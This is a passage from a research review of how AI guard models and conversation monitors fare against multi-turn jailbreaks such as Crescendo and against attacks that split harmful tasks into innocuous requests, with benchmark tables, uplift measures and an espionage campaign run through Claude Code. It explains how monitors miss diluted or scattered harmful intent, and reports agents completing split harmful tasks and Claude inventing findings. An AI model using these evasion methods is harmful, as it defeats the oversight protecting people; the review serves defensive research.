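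*Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that any method that checks a prompt in separate windows assumes at least one window will contain strong enough evidence of harmful intent. Overlapping the windows helps only a little. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that reads overlapping windows and flags the input if any window is unsafe. If each window is w tokens long and a new one starts every s tokens, any passage of up to w − s tokens falls entirely inside at least one window. The overlap keeps these short passages from being split at a boundary, but it cannot bring together pieces of a request that are further apart than a window. Longer windows capture more of the pieces together, but each piece then makes up a smaller share of the text in the window.

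A service can check the prompt both whole and in chunks. Chen and colleagues' method checks the whole prompt first and turns to chunks only if the guard finds nothing, so chunking never reverses a correct flag. But the whole-prompt check is weakest on long inputs, where scattered pieces are hardest to find. Ronchetti's method of scoring several positions worked well on long prompts, but those prompts were harmful throughout. The first, middle and last chunks each gave an AUC of at least 0.81 on their own, so the monitor did not need to combine information from different chunks.

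The harm may be easier to detect in the reply than in the prompt. If the model has gathered the scattered pieces into a plain answer, an exchange classifier can find concentrated evidence there, however long the prompt was. A disguised answer is harder to detect because the classifier must use the prompt to interpret it, and the passage that explains the disguise may be a few words among thousands.

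## Why do harmful conversations pass when each message looks harmless?

A user can also try to reach a harmful answer gradually over a conversation, often starting from a subject the model will discuss freely. This is called a multi-turn attack. The user writes every piece of a scattered prompt, but in a multi-turn attack the model writes much of the material, and each new message from the user builds on the model's earlier replies.

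Later messages therefore mean little on their own. A request to expand the second point is harmless or dangerous depending on what came before it, just like the "yes" that accepts an offer of dangerous instructions.

A monitor that reads only the latest message may judge that text correctly and still pass a harmful conversation, because it lacks the context. Supplying the earlier turns helps this monitor, but not one that already reads the whole conversation and misinterprets it.

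### Do extra turns make attacks more successful?

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 10,389 scripted attacks in *MultiBreak*, each two to six user messages long, covering 2,665 harmful aims. They trained language models to write the attacks, tested the attacks on other models, and retrained the attack-writing models on the ones that worked. For comparison, they used a different attack generator to write single prompts for the same aims. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often across the five target models, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts succeeded least, the success rate of six-turn attacks was up to 44.8 percentage points higher.

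That figure probably overstates the effect. Choosing the categories where single prompts did worst makes a large gap likely. The single prompts and the conversations had the same harmful aims and target models, but different systems wrote them. The researchers also kept a newly generated conversation only if it succeeded in at least 75% of trials across four open-weight models and their automated judges, while the single prompts weren't filtered this way.

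A smaller test used 50 new aims, apparently without selecting for success. It compared the original one-message prompts with conversations that the trained generators wrote from them.

| Target model | Single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Here the advantage of two to six turns was 3 to 13 points, and more than six made no consistent difference. The single-prompt figures are also uncertain, since 8% of 50 is only four successes. This time the single prompts had not been rewritten by an attack generator, so some of the gap may come from the rewriting rather than the turns.

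The automated judges add more uncertainty. On the full collection, Llama Guard classified 83% of the attacks on the DeepSeek model as successful, while GPT-4o-mini classified 27% as successful. In a sample of that model's replies checked by people, Llama Guard had marked 60% of the harmless ones as harmful, and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the human ones only 13% of the time. Multi-turn attackers may also get more tries, which is why *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares attacks under equal resources. Song and colleagues allowed one attempt per attack, but their training process was a long search for attacks that work.

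A cleaner test keeps the final request the same and adds or removes the conversation history. In *Automating Deception* (2025), adding the history raised GPT-4o Mini's compliance rate on requests about illegal activities from 0.7% to 33.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. Earlier turns can therefore greatly increase compliance, depending on the model. These tests all measure whether a model refuses, though, and a monitor is a separate system that may fail for other reasons.

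### When the earlier turns are missing

Testers can check whether a monitor lacks context by showing it more of the conversation and changing nothing else. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, did this with a detector that classifies a text by whether its embedding is closer to known harmful or known harmless examples. Their attacks used code words and spread instructions over several messages. When the detector read all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest, its accuracy rose from 77% to 89% and its false-positive rate fell from 51% to 22%.

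Given the mix of conversations in the test, those figures imply that the catch rate rose only slightly, from roughly 93% to 95%. The history mostly prevented false alarms. About half of the harmless conversations contained alarming words but had innocent aims, which are presumably easier to recognise with more text. Some of the improvement may also have come from the format, because Qiu and Li had set up the detector using complete prompts, and an accumulated history resembles a complete prompt more than a single message does.

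*AgentHazard* (2026) shows a larger effect on the catch rate. It divides harmful tasks for AI agents that operate a computer into steps that look harmless. No guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. With all the steps, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. Missing context explains the tasks that the guards flagged only after reading every step, but not the almost three quarters that even the best guard still missed. The Qwen3Guard models performed similarly despite ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they were limited by their training data rather than their size.

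Judging each message alone may become less useful as a conversation goes on. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated attacker kept talking to a model that had at first refused. After 30 to 40 turns, Llama Guard rated about half or more of the attacker's messages safe for much of the rest of the conversation. The model's replies were less safe than the attacker's messages and got worse towards the end. A monitor that read only the attacker's latest message would have had less to flag when the replies were most harmful.

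### When context makes a harmful reply look benign

Earlier turns can also push a monitor towards the wrong answer. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, examines how a model's activations change during Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

They probed the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct at its last layer, layer 31. They also probed a version with an added defence called circuit breakers, at layer 20, where the defence acts. Circuit breakers are a form of extra training that changes the model's activations on harmful text so that they point in a direction unrelated to the original, which disrupts the harmful answer as the model writes it.

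For each version, the researchers trained a small neural network as a probe on the replies in 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. The probes classified 99.7% and 99.9% of held-out tokens correctly. The researchers seem to have split the data by token rather than by reply, which would make such high scores easier to reach.

They then took five conversations that had ended in a harmful reply and varied how many of the preceding turns the model read, keeping the reply's words fixed. As they added turns, the probes generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. Most of the drop usually came with the first added turn, although one of the five conversations did not follow this pattern. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing, the share labelled harmful rose again. The same words could score as harmful or benign depending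 on what came before them.

When the researchers pasted the whole earlier conversation into a single user message, the results were nearly identical, so the division into turns did not explain them. When they prevented the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies, the share of harmful replies rose in some conversations and changed little in others, so the user's own messages must have contributed too.

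This may explain why the circuit breakers transferred so poorly. They were trained on the activations that harmful single-turn exchanges produce, so a conversation that keeps the activations close to those of harmless text does not trigger them. In automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful aims, the success rate was 64.2% against the standard model and 54.2% against the protected one. The original circuit breaker study had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. The two studies used different attacks and scoring, so their rates can't be compared precisely, but the defence nearly stopped single-turn attacks and lowered the success rate of Crescendo by only ten percentage points.

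Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. The training exchanges had no earlier turns, so any long history differed from the training data. Placing an equally long but unrelated conversation before the same harmful replies would help separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content. The sample is also small, with five hand-made attacks on one family of models. But an operator who trained a probe only on single exchanges would have the same problem under either explanation.

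### Does a gradient signal survive a conversation?

A gradient describes how each of a model's internal weights would have to change to make a given text more likely. GradSafe, a detector built for single prompts, computes the gradient that would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". For harmful prompts, these gradients tend to point in a similar direction. The detector compares the gradient g(x) for an input x with the average gradient for known harmful prompts:

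score(x) = cosine similarity of g(x) and g(harmful)

A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The calculation doesn't require the model to write anything, so a service could run it before the reply begins.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to conversations. They scored the user's messages one at a time or in groups of neighbouring messages, and kept the highest score. They also scored all the user's messages together. The attacks were 537 written by people and a separate set of 149 successful automated Crescendo conversations. The harmless comparison set was 2,000 real chats, matched in length to the human-written attacks. The table gives the AUCs.

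| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, adding messages made detection worse. At a 10% false-positive rate, the catch rate for human-written attacks fell from 51% with single messages to 32% with all of them. The researchers attribute the drop to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the gradient away from the harmful direction, much as filler text weakened the guards that Chen and colleagues tested. Missing context cannot explain the drop, because the longer inputs contained everything in the shorter ones. But on Qwen the order reversed, with every AUC close to chance, so short inputs do not always have an advantage.

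The detector did worse than guessing on Crescendo attacks when it scored two or more messages at a time, usually rating a successful attack as less suspicious than an ordinary chat. The attackers' messages were formal and neutral and rarely stated the aim, while real chats contain heated and sensitive material. Another 51 Crescendo attempts failed for technical reasons, and the researchers stored each as one blunt request, which allows a rough comparison with single prompts. When the detector scored one message at a time, the published averages imply an AUC of about 0.83 for those requests, compared with 0.50 for the successful conversations.

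Both explanations could apply to Crescendo. The harmful material was mostly in the model's replies, but the detector read only the user's messages. Even when it received all of them, it missed about half of the conversation.

The results also depended heavily on which harmless chats were used. The three-message version reached an AUC of 0.98 against 183 short, polished chats written by a language model, compared with 0.76 against real chats. The threshold that suited the model-written chats flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. Some of those flags were reasonable, because some of the real chats counted as harmless contained jailbreak text.

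The researchers tried three remedies, each compared with the three-message version:

- Subtracting or otherwise adjusting for the effect of the surrounding context lowered the AUC from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717. The adjustment apparently removed some of the harmful signal as well.
- Removing the directions typical of harmless conversation lowered it from 0.779 to 0.704 in a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 harmless chats.
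- Building the reference direction from multi-turn attacks gave 0.751 instead of 0.781. This pilot had only 20 conversations of each kind, too few to rule out a benefit.

### Reading the whole conversation and still getting it wrong

The most direct test of misreading is in *Calling the Bluff* (2026), which uses 60 pairs of dialogues, half in Chinese and half in English. Both dialogues in a pair end with the same message, but the earlier turns show that the speaker in one is reporting or opposing something harmful, while the speaker in the other is endorsing it or recruiting for it. A monitor that reads only the last message must give both the same verdict, so it can never get a pair right. Reading the full dialogues made almost no difference, as the models that did so got at most two of the 60 pairs right and flagged 55% to 72% of the harmless dialogues. The authors chose the labels themselves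 and call the test exploratory, and the dialogues are not jailbreaks, but a few bad labels could not explain such a large failure.

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler found much the same with actual multi-turn attacks in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. They used 14,038 conversations averaging about nine turns. Llama 3.3 70B caught 36.2% of the attacks when it read only the last four turns. When it read the full conversation and took a majority vote of three separate checks, it caught 37.0%, with a similar false-positive rate of just over 3%. Flagging a conversation if any one check was positive raised the catch rate to 47.1% and the false-positive rate to 5.8%.

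Those conversations still contained evidence of the attacks. At the same 5.8% false-positive rate, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of them. A far smaller model that the researchers trained on about 98,600 labelled conversations caught 92.1%, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Its training data included many of the same kinds of attack as the test, which must have helped, although the researchers removed overlapping conversations.

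When a monitor reads one message at a time and that message is uninformative, missing context is enough to explain the failure. But for the general-purpose guards and models in these tests, misreading the conversation seems to have caused more of the failures, because they still missed most of the same attacks when they were given the earlier turns. For those failures, training on conversations looks like a better remedy than a longer input.

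Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) give some support to this in *TRACE*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to examine the whole conversation before each answer, weigh an innocent explanation of the user's aims against a harmful one, and then answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. The average success rate across seven kinds of multi-turn attack fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. Protecting the original model with a version of Llama Guard 3 adapted to conversations lowered the rate only to 55.1%. The trained model still answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive prompts in full, about the same as before, so it had not just learned to refuse more.

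The training changed the model that answers, not just a separate monitor, so better reading of the conversation may not be the only reason fewer attacks succeeded. The training also covered five of the seven kinds of attack. On the other two, attackers succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time against the trained model, compared with 25.8% and 36.5% against the one with Llama Guard. The trained model still did better on these, but by much less than in the overall averages.

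## How much does splitting a task into harmless requests help a misuser?

A decomposition attack can spread its evidence over separate conversations, unlike a multi-turn attack, which leaves it in one. A monitor may be right to pass every piece. How much this matters depends on what the misuser gains. It matters very little if the answers add nothing to what a search engine or a freely downloadable model would have supplied.

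### From forbidden answers to leaked information

Safety tests in 2024 typically checked whether an attacker could get a forbidden answer out of a model. Glukhov and colleagues argued that such tests miss the information that leaks through many permissible answers. They measured the leak by its effect on the attacker, a small model that had to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Guard models had flagged all the questions as unsafe. Let p₀ be the probability that the small model gave to the correct answer at the start, and p₁ the probability after it had questioned a larger, safety-trained model. Then

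leakage = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

If the probability an attacker gives the right answer goes from 0.1 to 0.9, it rises ninefold, as it does from 0.001 to 0.009. With natural logarithms, the first rise counts as 1.98 and the second as only 0.02, because an attacker that still gives the right answer a probability below 1% has learned little it can use. On average, splitting the questions leaked more than PAIR, an automated jailbreak, and it set off the guards less often.

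*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the attacker two models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that mostly doesn't. The strong model did the hard but harmless part of each task, and the weak one did the easy but malicious part. One test had 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone completed none of them, Llama 2 70B alone completed 2.0%, and the two together completed 42.7%. When Llama did every part of the split task itself, it completed 3.3%, so nearly all the gain came from the stronger model's help rather than from the splitting. GPT-4 judged the code, and no security experts checked it.

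### What counts as uplift

Researchers call the gain over what a misuser could do anyway "uplift". Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for a set of harmful tasks as

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of a weak, unrestricted model alone

A high compliance rate on the pieces of a harmful task does not show how much the answers help a misuser. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions, then put them to eight other models. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest compliance rate, answering 98.6% of the questions without any refusal. But when a panel of language models compared the combined answers, larger models in the Qwen and Gemma families tended to give more practical help than smaller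 ones. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.2% of the questions, yet its combined answers were still competitive with those of the other models. The study ranks the models against each other but has no baseline for what the attacker could do without them, so it does not measure how much help they add. Agreement among some of the judges was also poor, and Liao and colleagues want experts to check the scores before anyone relies on them.

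For human misusers, the obvious baseline is what they could do with the internet alone. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a similar eight-week comparison in a laboratory, with 153 people who had little experience and models that had no safety classifiers. Both studies compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they cannot isolate the effect of splitting requests. Studies of decomposition usually replace the person with a weak model, which is far cheaper but an imperfect substitute.

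### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues found existing test questions unsuitable for measuring uplift. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set, so a misuser would have had no reason to split them. Weak models could already answer most of the questions in another set.

The replacement, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, has three criteria for its questions. A question must be too hard for weak models, so that there is room for uplift. Strong, safety-trained models must refuse it. A strong model without those refusals must be able to answer it, which shows that there is something to extract.

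GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of candidate questions. The researchers kept a question if three strong models agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused to answer it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% met all three conditions, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. The researchers used the strong models' agreed answers in place of an expert's answer key.

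Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download), stood in for the misuser and could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly. The improved method used a version of Qwen trained further to split questions.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Earlier decomposition | Improved decomposition |
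|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

The 49-point gap between GPT-5's first and last columns overstates the uplift, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer but a misuser who gets one can still guess. Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it did all the work itself, including answering the pieces. Against that baseline, GPT-5 provided an uplift of about 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 50.

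Gemini answered nearly two thirds of the questions when asked outright, and jailbreaks worked even better, so most of its uplift did not depend on splitting. Splitting made the most difference with GPT-5, where even the best jailbreak did worse than Qwen alone. With only 50 questions, though, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The uplift on the cybersecurity questions was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

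Brown and colleagues also tried splitting questions that the strong model would answer. This lowered accuracy, so splitting seems to help only by getting around refusals. It didn't get around all of them. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, so the models evidently still treated many of them as harmful.

### Judging the pieces separately and together

In the same study, Brown and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell the harmful pieces from pieces of questions on similar subjects that strong models answer freely. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on the split questions and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised these to 0.76 and 0.89. The harmful pieces would be easier to tell from ordinary traffic, because most of it has nothing to do with dangerous biology.

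A stateful defence can judge the user's whole record instead of judging each request alone. The simplest kind reads only the most recent requests, so it misses older evidence once a long run of harmless requests follows. Brown and colleagues therefore kept a buffer of the requests with the highest individual harm scores in each user's history, up to 30 per user. A second model then read the whole buffer and judged the user.

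The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the second model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but better at detecting what a set of them had in common.

The buffer helped most when harmful requests were rare. The next table shows precision (the share of flags that were correct) with thresholds set to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

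| Share of a misuser's requests that are harmful | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Even with the buffer, more than four in five flags were wrong. The paper calls this share a false-positive rate, a term that normally means the share of harmless users who are flagged. An even larger share of flags would be wrong in a service where misusers are rarer than in the test. A service could use such flags to choose accounts for closer review, but blocking every flagged user would mostly punish innocent people.

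The buffer also relies on harmful pieces scoring at least slightly higher than ordinary requests, because otherwise it will keep the wrong ones. And the service must be able to link requests from the same user. This is doubtful, because Anthropic has found a single network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities.

### Agents that carry out the pieces

Exam questions test what a misuser can learn, but an AI agent can also act, for example by changing files and sending messages. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, which tests decomposition attacks on agents. Its 253 harmful tasks are set in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat, and cover eight kinds of harm, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records.

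Most earlier benchmarks of agent safety did not target decomposition attacks. One of them, MT-AgentRisk, split existing harmful tasks, which can leave a piece that is still plainly harmful. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to be divisible from the start. They also checked whether the harm had happened, for example whether a particular record had changed. Three quarters of these checks used fixed rules instead of a language model as judge.

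Seven agents each received every task twice, once whole and once split into three to nine separate requests. The researchers cleared the conversation between requests, so only changes to the company's systems carried over. In the table, an agent counts as refusing a split task if it declined any of the requests, and as completing a task only if it passed every check.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
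|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Splitting tasks got past the agents' refusals. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake, such as writing a malformed command, and refusals accounted for at most 32% of failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. The two larger models refused more often, but most of their failures were also errors, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

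Uplift is harder to judge from these results because the baseline was weak. It was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with its refusals removed, and it completed none of the whole tasks. A misuser could now do much better. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone with the hardware can run it where no company monitors the requests. It completed 53.0% of the split tasks, which is more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 and 15 percentage points below the best closed agent. Compared with GLM-5.3, the closed agents offered modest uplift or none.

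Three guard models each judged the 1,522 pieces separately and labelled about 97% of them benign. Human labels on a sample of 150 mostly agreed. Since a task had six pieces on average, a guard that flags 3% of pieces would flag at least one in about 17% of tasks, if the flags were independent. DecompBench has no harmless tasks, so we can't tell whether that is better than the guards' ordinary false alarm rate. Pramod and colleagues' monitoring benchmark has 583 harmless multi-step tasks and 582 harmful ones.

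Agents may also leave evidence for the defender that separate chats do not. The pieces of a task in DecompBench fit together only because each left files or records for the next to use. A company that checks changes to its own systems could find the harm there even if every request looked routine.

### Splitting in documented misuse

All of these tasks are artificial. Liao and colleagues note that their experiments cannot show how common decomposition attacks are, because measuring this would require private logs from a working service. The public evidence consists of individual cases.

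Brown and colleagues cite two cases from early 2025. The man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel had asked ChatGPT several related questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb. In the other case, people applying for jobs under false identities used language models for cover letters and interview answers. Both fit the pattern of a harmful project made up of permissible requests. But people ordinarily ask about such things one at a time, so the splitting may not have been a tactic. A search engine could also have answered at least some of the questions.

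Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the splitting was more clearly deliberate. A group that Anthropic identifies as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks that, according to Anthropic, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

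Anthropic credits role-play as well as splitting, and says the role-play was key. The operators claimed to work for security firms and to be testing defences. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of cyberattack methods, likewise lists the discrete tasks, the crafted prompts and the false personas together. The case shows that attackers used splitting in a real operation that evaded Claude's safeguards for a while, but it doesn't show whether the operation would have failed without splitting.

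The attackers seem to have gained mainly speed and scale, which the benchmarks do not measure. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check the results.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein told VentureBeat that the requests were technical queries of five to ten words that each looked legitimate alone, and that the attack became visible only when the requests were viewed together. A monitor reading one request would have seen only a very short fragment of a larger task. The campaign's sustained activity eventually exposed it.

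### The misuser's skill

A misuser has to know how to divide the work and what to do with the answers. Automation removes some of this difficulty. Brown and colleagues split biology questions using a model that had only 7 billion parameters and could not answer the questions itself. However, they gave it the multiple-choice options, a hint that a real misuser would not have. GPT-4o split the DecompBench tasks and was given a description of the company's systems.

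Combining the answers takes ability too. In Jones and colleagues' coding test, Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate to 42.7% when paired with Llama 2 70B, but only to 4.0% when paired with the smaller Llama 2 13B. People may also fail to use all the help available. Zhang reports that language models working alone often did better than novices using them.

Anthropic reached a related conclusion from 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. High-risk actors now differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. The need for this ability does not seem to have kept decomposition attacks to a capable few. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of actor it investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the espionage campaign's way of working, and that free software reproduced much of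 the machinery behind it. These are the cases that Anthropic caught and chose to investigate, so they do not show how many would-be misusers try this and fail.

### Better models on both sides

Uplift shrinks as open-weight models improve, because the misuser starts from a higher baseline. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with four much larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B.

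| Misuser's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

The two Qwen models gained between 0 and 20 points. Kimi and Llama gained 26 to 47, but they started lower, partly because they refused some questions. A misuser can train such refusals out of an open-weight model fairly cheaply, so the Qwen results are probably the better guide to how much splitting helps. These runs split each question into only six pieces, without a specially trained splitter, so a more determined attacker might gain more. Still, the questions were too hard for weak models when the researchers chose them, but were no longer hard for the best open-weight models. A benchmark of uplift therefore needs new questions and a new baseline every time open-weight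 models improve.

Progress in closed models works in the other direction, because better answers to the pieces are more useful to combine. Liao and colleagues give a theorem about this. Let R be the chance that the combined answers produce something forbidden, and R* the same chance if the answers came from an ideal model of the training data. With k pieces, and Δ for the average amount by which the real model's loss on a whole answer exceeds the ideal model's,

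|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

As a model improves, Δ shrinks and R has to approach R*. If the training data contains the scattered ingredients of something dangerous, R* may be high, and a better model will eventually help to reassemble them. But the theorem barely constrains any particular model. With five pieces, it allows any value of R once Δ reaches 0.4, and long answers will usually exceed that because Δ adds up over every token.

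Newer closed models may also recognise more of the pieces. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each refused at least one piece in about 15% of the split DecompBench tasks, compared with about 6% for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents saw no earlier requests, so they must have reacted to something in the piece itself or in the files it led them to.

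## Do monitors that read the whole conversation close the gap?

A cumulative monitor, which also reads the earlier messages in a conversation, can detect that seven ordinary requests add up to a fraud. In tests from 2026, cumulative monitors caught clearly more tasks split across messages than monitors that read one message at a time. But at the thresholds used, they also flagged up to a tenth of harmless conversations, and their flags often came at the wrong moment.

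### What to read, when to judge and what to judge

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by what it reads, how often it gives a score, and what the score is about. It may read the latest message, the whole conversation, or only the messages from the user and from tools such as web search. It may give a score after every message or only after the agent replies. The score can be about whether the requests in the conversation serve a harmful goal or whether the agent's latest action is harmful.

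A monitor can also keep a running score instead of rereading everything. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes one called THRD, which combines the risk of the current turn, the history and the reply into a single number that gives older turns less weight. The choice of formula matters a lot, because an average hides the build-up that a cumulative monitor is supposed to detect. If five fragments each suggest a 0.05% chance of harm, their average is still 0.05%, but treating them as independent evidence, as in the earlier worked example, gives about 24%.

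Adding up scores across a conversation helps only if the individual messages score too low to be flagged. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of manipulation in conversations with agents, compared single-turn scores, cumulative scores and both together. The results were essentially identical because the attackers' turns already scored well above the threshold on their own. A fair test of a cumulative monitor needs attacks whose individual messages look harmless.

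### The misuse monitoring benchmark

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi built such a test, published in October 2026. They started from DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful agent tasks already split into innocuous-looking requests. It supplied 582 harmful sequences of three to thirteen requests each and 583 harmless multi-step tasks with the same structure. The collection contains only the user's requests, so they had a language model, Gemma 4 26B, write the agent's replies and invent the results of its tool calls.

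The full benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Besides these 1,165 conversations, it includes 582 harder versions of the harmful ones, with unrelated requests mixed in, and 1,644 copies in which the agent refuses partway through. The other 2,828 transcripts cover prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads.

Most earlier tests ask only whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation. This one also asks when. The researchers define a harm window:

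harm window = all messages from E to X

E is the agent's first commitment to a harmful action, and X is the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor's first flag counts as early if it comes before E and late if it comes after X.

In one transcript, the agent drafts an email meant to trick employees into revealing their passwords at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. At message 68, it mails stolen financial data to an outside address. The window for a timely flag therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. Flagging the draft would be early, and by message 71 the data would already have been sent. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, likewise argues for testing whether monitors intervene at the right time and whether their decisions stay stable as they receive more context.

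The researchers tested 17 configurations, of which 14 were prompted language models and three were guard models. The table shows the results with Gemma 4 26B as the prompted monitor. The catch rates and timing figures use thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. "None" means no threshold met that limit, and the brackets show the lowest achievable false-positive rate.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, split tasks | Caught | First flag in the harm window | AUC, prompt injection |
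|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reply alone, judging the action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Whole conversation, judging the latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Quotes picked from the conversation, judging the agent | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |
| Whole conversation, shorter prompt, judging the latest action | 0.911 | 93.7% | 34.2% | 0.852 |
| Whole conversation, judging the tasks' overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
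| User and tool messages, plain prompt | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 0.511 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% | 0.585 |
| User and tool messages, with a list of harms | 0.937 | 93.3% | 6.4% | 0.504 |
| The same, with reasoning | 0.958 | 93.7% | 24.2% | 0.574 |
| User and tool messages, with examples of split questions | 0.839 | None (31%) | None | 0.499 |
| The same, with reasoning | 0.875 | None (23%) | None | 0.508 |
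| User and tool messages, with examples of split agent tasks | 0.907 | None (15%) | None | 0.503 |
| The same, with reasoning | 0.925 | None (just over 10%) | None | 0.520 |
| User and tool messages, listing hypotheses about the user's goal | 0.960 | 92.7% | 20.1% | 0.583 |
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 0.913 | 83.4% | 41.6% | 0.803 |
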